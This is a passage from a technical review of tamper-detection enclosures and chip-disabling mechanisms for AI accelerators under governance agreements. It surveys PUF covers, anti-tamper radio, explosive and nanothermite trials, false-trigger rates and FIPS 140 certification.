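1. The device measures the 128 differences and subtracts the average of each group of 16. Warming tends to shift a whole group together, so this removes much of the effect of temperature.
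2. It rounds each reading. The scale runs from −10,000 to +10,000 points, divided into 40 bins of 500 points. The factory also stores how far each reading was from the center of its bin. A reading of 1,480 is close to the edge of the bin from 1,000 to 1,500, so the factory stores a correction of −230. If the same sensor later reads 1,520, the correction brings it to 1,290 and it stays in its bin.
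3. The factory generates a random key and adds redundancy with an error-correcting code. It combines the result with the bin numbers and stores the combination, known as helper data.
4. At each startup the device measures the cover again and uses the helper data to recover the encoded key, usually with a few errors. The code corrects them.
5. The device tries the key on its encrypted secrets. If they don't decrypt, it raises an alarm and erases them.

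Suppose the key is the single digit 7 and the code repeats it three times (real codes need much less repetition). If three sensors fall into bins 12, 31 and 5, the factory subtracts 7 from each and stores the results, 5, 24 and 38, as helper data (counting wraps around at 40). The next morning, the second sensor has drifted and the bins are 12, 32 and 5. Subtracting the helper data gives 7, 8 and 7, and the majority value is the correct key. After someone has drilled through the cover, the bins might be 20, 11 and 5. Subtraction then gives 15, 27 and 7, and the key is lost because no two values agree.

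An error-correcting code also corrects errors caused by damage. If it tolerates too few errors, a rise in temperature could lock the owner out, and if it tolerates too many, the device will release its key to someone who has carefully drilled a hole. Garb and colleagues adapt a code designed to keep a message from an eavesdropper whose line is noisier than the intended recipient's, treating a drilled enclosure as the noisier line. In simulations, this gave 100 bits of security from a 306-bit secret, which means that an attacker with a drilled enclosure would still face about 2^100 possibilities. They did not test the code on a finished device.

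### Drilling, repair and heat

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers in a temperature-controlled room, mainly to check that the keys would be unpredictable. They then drilled into several of them with an ordinary rotary tool. A cut electrode would have been enough to set off the alarm, so they disabled the check for cut electrodes to find out what they could detect from the capacitance readings alone.

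| Hole | Repair | Readings that changed bin, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm, near the start of an electrode | None | 127 |
| 0.3 mm, near the middle of an electrode | None | 47 |
| 5 mm | Cut electrodes reconnected | 18 |
| 0.3 mm | Cut electrodes reconnected | 8 |

Unrepaired holes do overwhelming damage, so the repaired ones are more worrying. Each lost reading is worth at least 3.46 bits. An attacker who had all the other readings would need to guess 62 bits after the repaired 5-millimeter hole, which Immler and colleagues no longer consider out of reach. After the small repaired hole, the attacker would need to guess only about 28 bits, or some 200 million possibilities, which an ordinary computer could search quickly. The attacker would first have to get the remaining readings out of a chip underneath the cover, and the researchers did not know how anyone could do that through one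 small hole. A second check, which measures the absolute capacitance of each crossing, would also have detected both repaired holes.

The attacker had some help in these tests. Before making the 5-millimeter hole, the researchers had opened the target chip and left out its heatsink, and they repaired one layer of the cover from the inside before mounting it. They also used their knowledge of that cover's readings to choose where to drill the small hole. A state could do better in other respects. For example, the researchers lacked the tools to patch a hole with a piece cut from another cover, and could only argue that this would be difficult. X-ray images showed the mesh clearly but gave no useful information about the key.

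The cover's reliability depends on how many more errors damage causes than normal operation does. Immler and colleagues found that temperature changes typically put no more than three to five readings in the wrong bin, while the best repair of a damaged cover left eight wrong. An error-correcting code would have to tolerate five errors and reject eight.

Temperature tests leave some doubt about the gap between the effects of heat and drilling. Immler and colleagues put three covers through a cycle from −20°C to +60°C. In one representative group of readings, the drift after correction was under 130 points, and they chose the bin width to allow for it. Garb and colleagues later analyzed data from the same project and found changes of up to 1,500 points at 60°C, the width of three bins, though most readings changed by less than 700. Drilling increased the standard deviation of the readings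 by 787 points and heat by only 207, so a code that used the pattern of errors could probably distinguish them. But an enclosure designed for a drift of 130 points might lose its key at high temperatures.

Most of the covers' readings returned to within 30 points of their original values after several rounds of drying at 110°C and exposure to humid air at 90°C. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which had not been fixed in place with resin as they would be in a finished product. The researchers did not age the measuring circuit.

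The same group's first version, a 2018 envelope called B-TREPID, wraps all the way around a circuit board. Garb and colleagues report that researchers measured 50 of these envelopes, each 18.5 by 9 centimeters, and that a 0.3-millimeter hole destroys two electrodes and 80 of at most 560 bits. These results are close to those for the cover, which suggests that the principle does not depend on the enclosure's shape.

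### What a battery-free enclosure cannot do

Petrie and Aarne see two main weaknesses in using a PUF for flexHEG. The first is that generating the key might take seconds, while active sensors respond in closer to milliseconds. An attacker who breaks in while the machine is running could finish before the device next checks its key.

The cover that Immler and colleagues built is faster, reading all 128 differences in about 38 milliseconds, or 384 if the device averages ten readings to reduce noise. After startup, it also keeps checking for cut electrodes and sudden changes in capacitance, without regenerating the key. This active sensing runs on the machine's ordinary power supply, but the device also needs enough stored energy to finish erasing its secrets if an attacker cuts the power. An accelerator in a data center runs nearly all the time, so it would rely on active sensing for most of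 its life. The PUF would protect it during shipping, storage and waits for repair, when a battery is most troublesome.

The second weakness is that the key is exposed whenever the device uses it. The readings and the key pass through wires and registers, where a fine probe or a laser might pick them up. Petrie and Aarne consider a PUF with enough randomness to generate many different keys, so that the device doesn't have to read the same information repeatedly. This doesn't work well for stored data, because the device has to decrypt it with the same key every time. They prefer to put the wires where nobody can reach them without first destroying the PUF. The measuring chip in the tested design sits under the cover, so whether this protection works depends on holes like the repaired ones in the table.

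### Radio inside the case

A mesh has to cover every surface, but radio waves from a single antenna fill the whole case. They reflect off the walls and components many times, and a second antenna receives the sum of the reflections. A new object in the case changes that sum. An anti-tamper radio records the signal once in a trusted setting and compares every later measurement with that recording.

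In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues measured signal strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. The deviation at each frequency is (*a* − *b*)^2 / (*a*^2 + *b*^2), where *a* is the initial strength and *b* is the current strength. It is 0 if the strength has not changed and 0.2 if it has doubled. The device averages the deviations over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

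The first tests used an empty aluminum box, 60 by 31 by 11 centimeters, with a grid of small holes in the lid. A robot lowered metal needles through the holes. The radio reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimeters thick once it was at least 16 millimeters inside the box. Adding a computer board or a sheet of radio-absorbing material made needles harder to detect, though a slightly thicker needle remained detectable at every position.

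Staat and colleagues then tested a working Dell rack server. For ten days, its fans ran continuously and its processors alternated between idle and full load about every three hours, which changed their temperature by more than 20°C. The robot repeatedly inserted a needle 1 millimeter thick to a depth of 40 millimeters. Before the test, the researchers took 300 measurements of the untouched server and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most.

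With the threshold just high enough to avoid any false alarm, the radio detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 holes using a professional measuring instrument. Using radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108. The needle could fit through 170 holes, but the researchers tested only the 117 in the part of the case that the antennas covered well. If the measuring instrument had missed the needle at all the others, it would have detected it at about two-thirds of the 170. More antennas would presumably help.

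Two other details make the result weaker than it looks. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the ten days of data, so that it would give no false alarms, and the experiment therefore did not measure how often a server in the field would raise one. They had also drilled the holes in advance, which made the attack easier because drilling into a running server might itself disturb the signal.

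The radio is least sensitive near the walls. In the empty box, it detected a 0.3-millimeter needle only once the needle was about 10 millimeters inside. Staat and colleagues point out that a server's main board usually lies close to the bottom of the case, so an attacker working from below might go undetected. The tests used only metal needles. A plastic needle carrying a very thin wire would disturb the radio waves much less, and Staat and colleagues left testing one for future work.

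The radio needs a battery, as a mesh does, and the device has to treat any loss of power as a break-in. But the radio can be used again after a repair, unlike a mesh, because a technician can open the case, replace a part, close the case and record a new reference signal. This would suit data centers, where parts fail often, but someone other than the operator has to record the new reference. Otherwise the operator could install a probe during the repair, and the device would accept it as part of the machine.

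**Manipulating the signal.** Staat and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not predict how an intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues drop that assumption in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025). An attacker with a copy of the machine could measure how a needle changes the signal, then transmit another signal that cancels the change. This is a realistic concern for governance hardware because the operator may own thousands of identical machines.

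Their defense is a circuit board with 64 small reflectors, each of which can reverse the waves it reflects, changing the radio pattern in the case. If the settings are random and secret, the attacker doesn't know which signal to cancel. The researchers tested this in a working desktop PC by inserting a needle 0.3 millimeters thick to a depth of 20 millimeters at 250 positions. They calculated the effect of a cancelling signal from their measurements rather than transmitting one. Without the secret settings, the signal would have hidden most of the evidence of the needle. With the secret settings and a radio signal 320 megahertz wide, the system would have missed fewer than 10 percent of the insertions.

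The reflectors also help with a more ordinary problem. The original system used 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, which could conflict with regulations and with other equipment. Over that whole range the radio missed none of the 250 needles in the desktop PC. When the researchers narrowed the signal to 20 megahertz, it missed 77 percent at one of the better frequencies. They then adjusted the reflectors to reduce the influence of a fan, again with a 20-megahertz signal:

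| Reflector settings | Fan when threshold was set | Fan during test | Needles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 24% | 0% |
| Random | Off | On | 7% | 83% |
| Random | On | On | 77% | 0% |
| Optimized | Off | Off | 25% | 0% |
| Optimized | Off | On | 20% | 2.4% |
| Optimized | On | On | 23% | 0% |

With random reflector settings, a single fan made the narrow signal almost useless. Optimizing the settings nearly removed the fan's effect, but the radio still missed about a fifth of the needles. The false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent is also far too high for a device that measures continuously, because at four measurements a second it would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Optimizing the reflectors also conflicts somewhat with keeping them unpredictable, since the device would need to switch secretly among many settings that all suppress the fan's effect.

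### Meshes that move

An attacker needs time and a steady hand to bypass a mesh. In *Can't Touch This*, Götte and Scheuermann (2021) propose spinning the mesh around the protected device, a design they call an inertial hardware security module. Because nobody can work on the mesh while it moves, it can be coarse and cheap, made from standard circuit boards. An accelerometer on the mesh detects if someone slows it down. Staat and colleagues give the speed as more than 500 revolutions per minute, and Götte and Scheuermann's slides compare the wear and power consumption to those of a PC fan or hard disk.

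*Can't Touch This* describes a prototype built from off-the-shelf parts and concludes that a coarse mesh with an automotive accelerometer already offers a useful level of security. The prototype served mainly to solve engineering problems, such as getting power and data to the moving part. The paper shows the setup for the accelerometer measurements without the vertical strips of mesh that would close the prototype's sides, so those measurements are little evidence of how well a complete enclosure would resist an intruder.

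A spinning mesh looks hard to apply to an accelerator. The server in the radio experiment was 45 centimeters wide and 9 high. A mesh turning around its long axis would need a clear circle about 46 centimeters across, which is about the height of five such servers stacked. Every pipe and cable would have to enter along the axis. A spinning mesh might make more sense for a small separate module that holds the keys, although the links between that module and the accelerator would then need their own protection.

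### From a circuit board to an accelerator

Meshes and PUF covers have more detailed evidence, but it comes from small boards that produce little heat. Immler and colleagues tested PUF covers at up to 60°C in a chamber that warmed everything slowly and evenly, and their measuring circuit used 0.6 watts. One side of an accelerator's enclosure would be next to a chip giving off up to 1,200 watts, while the other might be next to cold coolant. The temperature difference between the sides would change whenever a job started or stopped. Subtracting the average reading of a group of sensors corrects for temperature only if the sensors all warm up together. A mesh on the cooler outer wall of a tray would be less affected by these temperature changes than one close to the chip.

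Protecting a larger enclosure is partly a matter of cost. Covering all sides of a server as large as the one in the radio test would take about 46 covers of the tested size. A single circuit would need nearly 2 seconds to read them in turn, so the objection from Petrie and Aarne would apply again. Giving each cover its own circuit would keep the time at 38 milliseconds and use about 28 watts in total, which is very little compared with the power used by four accelerators. Manufacturing may be the greater obstacle. Some factories offer tracks 0.025 millimeters wide, but Immler and colleagues chose 0.1 millimeters because finer tracks over a large area are more likely to have breaks and short circuits.

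The radio method scales up more easily and is the only one of these methods tested on a running server, but the machines' flat shape is a problem for it. A liquid-cooled tray one standard rack unit high is about 4.4 centimeters tall. If the radio is as insensitive within a centimeter of the top and bottom as it was in the aluminum box, it would have trouble detecting intrusions in nearly half of the tray, including the part that holds the circuit boards.

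The effects of vibration and openings are largely unexplored. Both radio studies included fans, and the 2025 study shows how much a fan can impair detection. The tests of meshes and PUF covers did not include vibration. The effect of coolant on radio detection is also unknown. Water strongly absorbs radio waves at these frequencies, so a water-filled plastic hose could create a blind area behind it, and a bubble in the water might be mistaken for an intrusion. The holes in the test lids were 2.5 millimeters wide, far smaller than the wavelength, and had almost no effect on the signal. An opening for a coolant pipe could be several times wider, and a cable through the wall might carry radio signals in and out. In a mesh, every pipe and cable needs a gap in the tracks, and the tests by Immler and colleagues did not examine the seams.

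False alarms would probably determine whether an operator could tolerate any of these sensors. Even if the ten-day server test had used a threshold fixed in advance and produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 10 days (by the statistical rule of three, at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a data center with 100,000 accelerators in 25,000 trays would have 7,500 false alarms a day. To show with the same confidence that the whole site would have fewer than one a year, testers would need 75,000 tray-years without a false alarm.

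Requiring two different sensors to agree would considerably reduce false alarms. Petrie and Aarne instead suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker cannot get in by defeating just one. Each added sensor then brings its own false alarms. A data center could tolerate some false alarms if they only call an inspector, but far fewer if each one destroys a working accelerator.

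## Trials of disabling a chip after tampering

Once a sensor detects an intrusion, the enclosure has to act before the attacker reaches anything useful. Commercial security modules protect their secrets by erasing their keys. But an AI accelerator can still compute without its keys, so enforcing a limit against an overt adversary requires permanently disabling the chip. The published trials of chip destruction used small test circuits, a memory chip and an older Nvidia accelerator, the P100.

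### What key erasure leaves behind

The IBM 4769 cryptographic coprocessor is a plug-in card that stores and uses keys. According to its installation manual (IBM, 2021), the card keeps its device key in battery-backed memory, which it erases if a tamper sensor goes off or the batteries lose power. The card then never works again, because it can't operate without the key. An accelerator mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, which requires no secret, so erasing a key wouldn't necessarily disable it.

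A key can be erased quickly because it is only a few dozen bytes long, but model weights take longer. Overwriting the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100 at 3,000 gigabytes a second would take about 27 milliseconds, and the chip would need power throughout. The H100's identity key is harder to erase than IBM's because Nvidia burns it into fuses, which keep their contents without power. A guarantee processor added to the machine could hold a separate key in battery-backed memory, but destroying the accelerator's key would probably require Nvidia's help.

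Someone also has to find out when a device has erased its keys, because otherwise the operator might later pass off the compromised accelerator as sound. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any accelerator that stops sending it. This would help against a covert adversary, but a state that has openly left a treaty can ignore the inspectors.

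Designers could make erasure more damaging by encrypting something that the accelerator needs. Firmware is a poor choice because one leaked copy would restore every chip. Petrie and Aarne also mention encrypting the tuned coefficients that an accelerator needs to run properly, but an attacker who obtained the manufacturer's tuning procedure could restore those too. For early systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest wiping the boot ROM, which holds the code a machine needs to start, as a stopgap. An operator with thousands of identical machines might be able to copy the missing code from an intact one.

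### Ways to disable the chip itself

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator permanently. The simplest uses large capacitors that charge while the machine is running. After an intrusion, they discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage high enough to destroy those parts. This needs only fairly simple additions to the surrounding circuit, so it suits existing accelerators. But the surge might burn out replaceable parts on the board before it damages the processor. The capacitors also lose their charge when the machine is off, unless the enclosure's battery maintains it.

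Antifuses would go inside the chip. An antifuse is a gap in a circuit that becomes a permanent connection when the chip applies a high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through the accelerator and make it work only if they are in a particular configuration. Triggering many at once would then cause damage all over the chip that an attacker would find very hard to repair. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective but unsuitable for existing chips, because the manufacturer has to design it in from the start.

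The most experimental option is nanothermite, which reacts very quickly and gives off intense heat. A layer of it on the chip could destroy the circuits underneath. Kan, Ren and colleagues (2023) report in *Research on Energetic Micro-Self-Destruction Devices with Fast Responses* that earlier nanothermite devices took milliseconds to tens of seconds to respond, while explosives took microseconds.

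| Method | What stops working | Speed | Chipmaker's help | Existing accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key erasure | Signing and decryption, but not computing | Almost instant for a key | Needed for keys inside the accelerator | Yes, for keys in an added processor |
| Capacitor discharge | The chip, if the surge reaches vital circuits | No measurement on an accelerator | No change to the main chip | Well suited |
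| Antifuses | The chip | No measurement on an accelerator | Essential | Unsuitable |
| Nanothermite | The chip | Under 10 milliseconds in a test on a small chip | Not needed for an add-on | Possible, if the chip can still be cooled |
| Explosives | The chip, in some trials | Microseconds | Not needed | Possible, with a modified heatsink |

Disabling a chip within milliseconds is fast enough against most tools. A drill that advances one centimeter a second moves only a tenth of a millimeter in 10 milliseconds. KAUST's *Self-destructible electronics is a Mission Impossible no more* (2017) describes a gentler but slower mechanism, a polymer that swells to about seven times its volume when heated and cracks a thin silicon chip in less than 10 seconds. The same drill could travel up to 10 centimeters in that time. The polymer also activates at a little over 80°C, so normal operation might trigger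 it. With the 2-centimeter copper wall considered for an H100, the chip would reach 82°C whenever the outside of the copper was at 40°C.

### Tests on small chips

The best-documented nanothermite device is an add-on module from LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory, for destroying memory chips that hold classified data. In *Developing a highly responsive miniaturized security device* (2022), Sevely, Wu and colleagues write that the reaction breaks up the chip in less than a millisecond, but their demonstration supports a more cautious figure of less than 10 milliseconds for one silicon chip. Either would be fast enough for an enclosure. The module would be attractive for existing hardware because it needs no special chip design.

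An accelerator is much larger than the test chip, which had a volume of about 120 cubic millimeters. An H100's silicon covers about 820 square millimeters and, at a typical wafer thickness of 0.78 millimeters, has more than five times that volume. A B200 has about twice as much silicon as an H100. Sevely and colleagues found that the speed and effectiveness of the reaction depend heavily on the amount of material, so the result for a small chip is weak evidence about a large one. The layer would also sit where an accelerator needs close contact with its cooler, and it would have to survive years of heating and cooling without going off.

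Work at the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell comes closer to the antifuse idea. At a chip conference in February 2024, Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues presented *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction*, which describes a PUF made of transistors that can destroy itself by raising its own voltage. According to Moore (2024), in *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes*, the extra current pushes metal atoms out of place until some of the wires break. Applying 2.5 volts to transistors meant for less than 1 also punctures their insulation and causes short circuits.

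Hunt-Schroeder's dissertation, *Enhancing Chip Security With Physical Unclonable Functions And Self-Destruction*, describes a chip that destroys the data behind its key and can no longer authenticate itself. Marvell's account, *Self-Destructing Encryption Keys and Static and Dynamic Entropy in One Chip*, also describes keys that self-destruct. An accelerator with this circuit would permanently lose the ability to authenticate itself but could go on computing. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported that the technique would "render the chip unusable", which is a broader effect than either document describes.

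The Vermont work shows that a modern chip can irreversibly damage selected parts of itself on command, without explosives. *Tamper-sensitive pre-formed ReRAM-based PUFs* (2022) reports a similar result with a different kind of memory, where a fixed voltage was enough to destroy a whole array of key-generating cells. To disable an accelerator, a designer would have to put self-damaging structures throughout its computing circuits and show that an attacker could not bypass the damaged ones. The Vermont researchers had applied for a patent but told Seven Days they did not know how or when they would bring the idea to market.

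### Eight trials on Nvidia P100s

The only trials on AI hardware used explosives. Mehmet Sencan, a hardware developer working on the governance of AI computing, described them in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas. The aim was to find the smallest commercially available device that would reliably destroy a GPU with little damage to its surroundings. Licensed specialists handled the explosives. Six of the eight trials used a commercial detonator, the kind of device Sencan proposes, and two used other explosives.

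| Outcome | Detonator | Other explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Chip destroyed | 2 | 2 |
| Chip dislodged | 1 | 0 |
| Chip intact, or effect absent or unclear | 3 | 0 |

Only two of Sencan's six detonator trials destroyed the chip, and one of those took place in conditions unlike the inside of a server. These results don't establish his conclusion that the detonators can reliably destroy the critical parts of a GPU when properly positioned. A chip that has merely come off its board might still be useful to a laboratory.

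The failures are not strong evidence against the final design either, because Sencan changed the setup between trials while looking for one that worked. He tried the arrangement he recommends once, and it succeeded. But one success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent (at 95 percent confidence). To show with the same confidence that it works at least 99 percent of the time, he would need about 300 successes in a row.

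Sencan also cites the detonators' long record in oil and gas wells. That record is good evidence that a detonator will go off when triggered, but not that the blast will destroy a GPU.

How reliably the mechanism must disable chips depends on how many working chips the attacker needs. A thief who wants one model's weights needs the mechanism to fail only once. If a state opened 100,000 single-accelerator enclosures and the mechanism failed in 6.5 percent of them, the state would have 6,500 working accelerators, roughly enough for the three-month training run considered earlier.

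None of the trials tested a complete tamper response. The experimenters set off the explosives themselves, and Sencan leaves the connection to tamper sensors for future work. Blocking the trigger signal might be easier for an attacker than protecting the chip from the blast. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research needs, describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited, and these trials add little to it.

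### False triggers

A tamper response that destroys hardware will sometimes do so by mistake. IBM's manual warns that "tampering or accident" can set off the card's sensors, and that there is no recovery from either. If a data-center company had 100,000 enclosures, each with a 0.1 percent chance of a false trigger in a year, it would lose about 100 enclosures a year. That would mean losing about 100 accelerators if each enclosure held one, 400 if each were a tray of four, and 7,200 if each were a rack of 72.

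In each case, the annual loss is 0.1 percent of the company's accelerators, because 100,000 racks hold far more of them than 100,000 boards. But a rack needs more sensors, so there are more chances for error. If the sensors in each of its 18 trays could misfire independently and destroy the whole rack, the annual loss would rise to about 1.8 percent.

Operators could probably tolerate a false-trigger rate of 0.1 percent a year. Among 100,000 accelerators, that would disable 100, adding less than 1 percent to the 14,000 hardware faults a year estimated from Meta's figures. But each false trigger would be more harmful than a typical fault because a restart could not undo it.

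Showing that an enclosure achieves such a low rate would be harder. Testers would need about 3,000 enclosure-years without a false trigger to show this with 95 percent confidence. The ten-day radio test on a server ruled out only rates above about 110 false triggers a year, which is some 100,000 times as high.

Many enclosures could also trigger together, a risk that an average rate does not measure. IBM tells owners to keep its card between 5°C and 40°C during operation to protect the key. If accelerator enclosures had a similar limit, a cooling failure in one hall could destroy thousands of chips in an afternoon.

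A milder response to ambiguous events would reduce this risk. Thales' *Tamper Events*, part of the documentation for its Luna security modules, describes cards that lock themselves if they overheat or someone removes them. By default, the owner's security officer can clear the alarm and return the card to service. For governance hardware, someone other than the operator would have to do this. An enclosure could lock the accelerator when it overheats and destroy it only when several sensors indicate a break-in. However, an attacker who made a break-in look like overheating would have an intact chip to work on.

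### Safety and transport

Explosives would cost about $9 per detonator, or $900,000 for 100,000 accelerators, but the precautions would probably cost much more. Sencan lists permits for storage and handling, staff training, shipping tests and classifications, blast containment, and disposal procedures, all of which may vary by country. He calls the approach suitable for immediate deployment but leaves for future work the certified containment that would let people handle and ship the devices without a license.

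Repairs would make these rules a daily concern. A large data center has dozens of hardware faults a day, and any that needed a repair could bring technicians close to live explosives. The plan to send sealed trays to a supervised repair shop would also mean transporting explosives by road. The published results include no measurements of damage to neighboring equipment, such as the coolant pipes in a liquid-cooled rack.

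Capacitors and antifuses avoid most of these problems, although large charged capacitors can give a dangerous shock. The battery that powers the sensors can also be dangerous. IBM warns that the lithium cells in its card can cause fire or burns if crushed or heated above 100°C.

### The risk of sabotage

A device that can destroy an accelerator could also be used against the accelerator's owner. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state might plant a backdoor in flexHEG hardware and use it to sabotage a rival's chips. A signal or timer could disable them all at once, or the hardware could introduce subtle errors that slow the rival's research, as the Stuxnet malware secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges.

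China's internet regulator has demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) notes that the United States was then considering the Chip Security Act, which included an assessment of ways to stop unauthorized use. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia objects that kill switches "create single points of failure" and cites the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from the 1990s in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

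Petrie and colleagues reply that the tamper sensors and the response would be fully self-contained, with no remote trigger. This answers much of Nvidia's objection, which concerns switches that an outsider can operate. A self-contained design also rules out some convenient features. The Vermont researchers, for example, hope that consumers will be able to destroy a chip with a command before recycling it, but an accelerator that accepted such a command over a network would be what the Chinese regulator feared.

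A self-contained tamper response can still be open to remote attack. If heat or a loss of power can trigger it, a hacker who takes over a data center's cooling or power controls might destroy its chips without sending them any signal. Limiting automatic destruction to clear physical breaches would remove most of this risk, but the enclosure would then need its own battery to keep working through power cuts.

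A planted timer would need no outside signal, so the owner would have to rely on inspecting the design. A rival state could fairly easily examine capacitors and a simple trigger circuit outside the accelerator. Antifuses would be much harder to check, because they would be spread through a chip whose design is a trade secret. They offer the most thorough way to disable an accelerator without explosives, but a buyer would have little way to confirm that only the tamper sensors could set them off.

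## The record of enclosures and seals already in use

Banks have used tamper-responsive enclosures for decades, partly to stop their own staff from learning customers' PINs. International inspectors use seals and cameras to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material. Both groups have had to assume that the people with physical access might be the attackers, although neither has had to protect an AI accelerator.

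### What FIPS 140 tests

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that store and use keys. Accredited laboratories test each product, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Canadian counterpart then validate the results. The standard has four levels, which SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes as running from basic software to fully hardened modules. The physical requirements are roughly as follows:

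| Level | Physical protection required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show evidence of tampering |
| 3 | A strong case or hard resin, and erasure of the keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any direction and trigger immediate erasure, plus protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

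A Level 3 module has to react when someone opens its door, but not when someone cuts through its wall. In *Tamper Resistance*, a security engineering textbook chapter, Anderson (2020) calls the gap between Levels 3 and 4 "huge" and says experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. IBM engineers had originally proposed six levels. The government adopted the lowest three as Levels 1 to 3 and the highest as Level 4, and many of the better commercial products fell between Levels 3 and 4. A rule that merely required "FIPS-validated" governance hardware could therefore give very little protection against an operator.

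The overall level also covers areas such as software and key management, and it equals the product's rating in its weakest area. One version of the IBM 4758 coprocessor received Level 4 for physical security but only Level 3 overall, according to a certificate from 2000 reproduced by Cryptsoft. Anyone comparing enclosures needs the physical security rating, which a product's advertising may omit.

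One AI accelerator, Nvidia's H100, now has a FIPS certificate. NIST validated it in July 2026, about four years after the chip's launch. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* gives its overall rating as Level 2, which requires that physical tampering leave evidence. The certificate is useful to cloud customers who want assurance about the chip's cryptography, but it doesn't change Nvidia's exclusion of sophisticated physical attacks.

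Even for Level 4, the laboratories check a product against a list of requirements and do not estimate what it would cost a particular attacker to get in. NIST (2025) states on its certificates that "no reliability test has been performed" and that it gives no warranty. A certificate therefore provides no false-alarm rate, which an operator with 100,000 enclosures would need. It also applies only to the exact version the laboratory tested.

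Some memory chips keep traces of their contents after losing power, especially when cold, so an attacker might recover a key that the device had supposedly erased. Anderson warns that a product might pass a test for this with one make of memory chip and fail with the same make bought a year later. In one security module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90 percent of the memory bits that had held the keys returned to their old values when the power came back on. Governance hardware would also keep its keys for years, so it would need to move or re-encode them regularly.

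IBM's engineers divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations, and IBM designed the 4758 to stop the last group. Anderson considers the division dated because outsiders can now rent the best equipment, such as a focused ion beam for about $100 an hour. But a state would still have advantages that no evaluation reproduces, above all years to work and thousands of identical devices to practice on.

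If a laboratory made ten independent attempts to get past an enclosure and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent (at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, an operator who wanted 6,500 unlocked accelerators, each in its own enclosure, would have to attack about 25,000 and would ruin 18,500 of them. A company would struggle to explain so many ruined accelerators, but a state that had openly left a treaty would not have to.

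### Level 4 products from IBM and Private Machines

The IBM 4758, a plug-in card that banks used to protect PINs and keys, was the first commercial product to reach the top level. Its designers wrapped the electronics in a metal shield to block stray radio signals, then in a plastic membrane containing four overlapping patterns of conductive tracks. They set the package in a material chemically similar to the membrane, so that an attacker cutting through it would struggle to find the tracks. They also filtered the power supply to keep fluctuations in the current from revealing what the processor was doing.

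Anderson and his students at Cambridge put considerable effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005, and "never figured out how to attack the hardware". Their failure is better evidence of security than a certificate, because the group was skilled and success would have helped its reputation. But the evidence comes from one university group and a product that, unlike an AI accelerator, produced little heat. An intelligence agency that found an attack would also have good reason to keep it secret.

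IBM has since sold several successors, including the 4767, 4769 and 4770. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating, all made by IBM or a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but the makers had published little about their defenses, and Petrie and Aarne thought it unclear how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state. They also mention rumors of more advanced protection in secret US government projects, which outsiders cannot assess.

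Private Machines makes the closest existing equivalent to an enclosed accelerator, an enclosure that surrounds an entire small server. NIST's *Certificate #3932* describes the company's ENFORCER R1 as a Level 4 enclosure that erases its secrets immediately after physical tampering. On HashiCorp's *Private Machines* page, the company advertises a related product, the SRX1, as the first cloud-ready server with a Level 4 certificate and promises to keep unauthorized parties away from data and computation "even with physical access and even when compelled".

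The ENFORCER R1 shows that a Level 4 enclosure can hold more than a single card, but it differs from an accelerator mainly in how much cooling it needs. *ENFORCER R1*, a page on the certificate-tracking site sec-certs, lists hardware versions that match the names of small Supermicro server boards. The processors on those boards use at most about 110 watts, while a tray of four B200s gives off nearly 5 kilowatts, more than 40 times as much.

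The official status of these products has changed since Petrie and Aarne counted them. NIST validated them under FIPS 140-2, which it has replaced with FIPS 140-3. It planned to move all FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list after September 21, 2026.

| Product | Rating | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4767 | FIPS 140-2, Level 4 | On the historical list |
| IBM 4769 | FIPS 140-2, Level 4 | Covered by the September 2026 deadline |
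| IBM 4770 | FIPS 140-2, Level 4 | Covered by the deadline, with two FIPS 140-3 versions in review |
| ENFORCER R1 | FIPS 140-2, Level 4 | Covered by the deadline |
| ENFORCER R2 | FIPS 140-3, level not shown on NIST's list | Validated on November 9, 2026 |

NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), which covers a version of the 4770, has an expiry date of September 21, 2026. In early December, NIST's active list included no IBM coprocessor among the products validated since October 2024, because the two new 4770 applications were still in review, as NIST's *Modules In Process List* of November 30 shows. The lapse is administrative and is not evidence that anyone has broken an IBM enclosure. But it leaves the ENFORCER R2 as the only product in the table known to have a current certificate, and the active list does not confirm that its level is 4.

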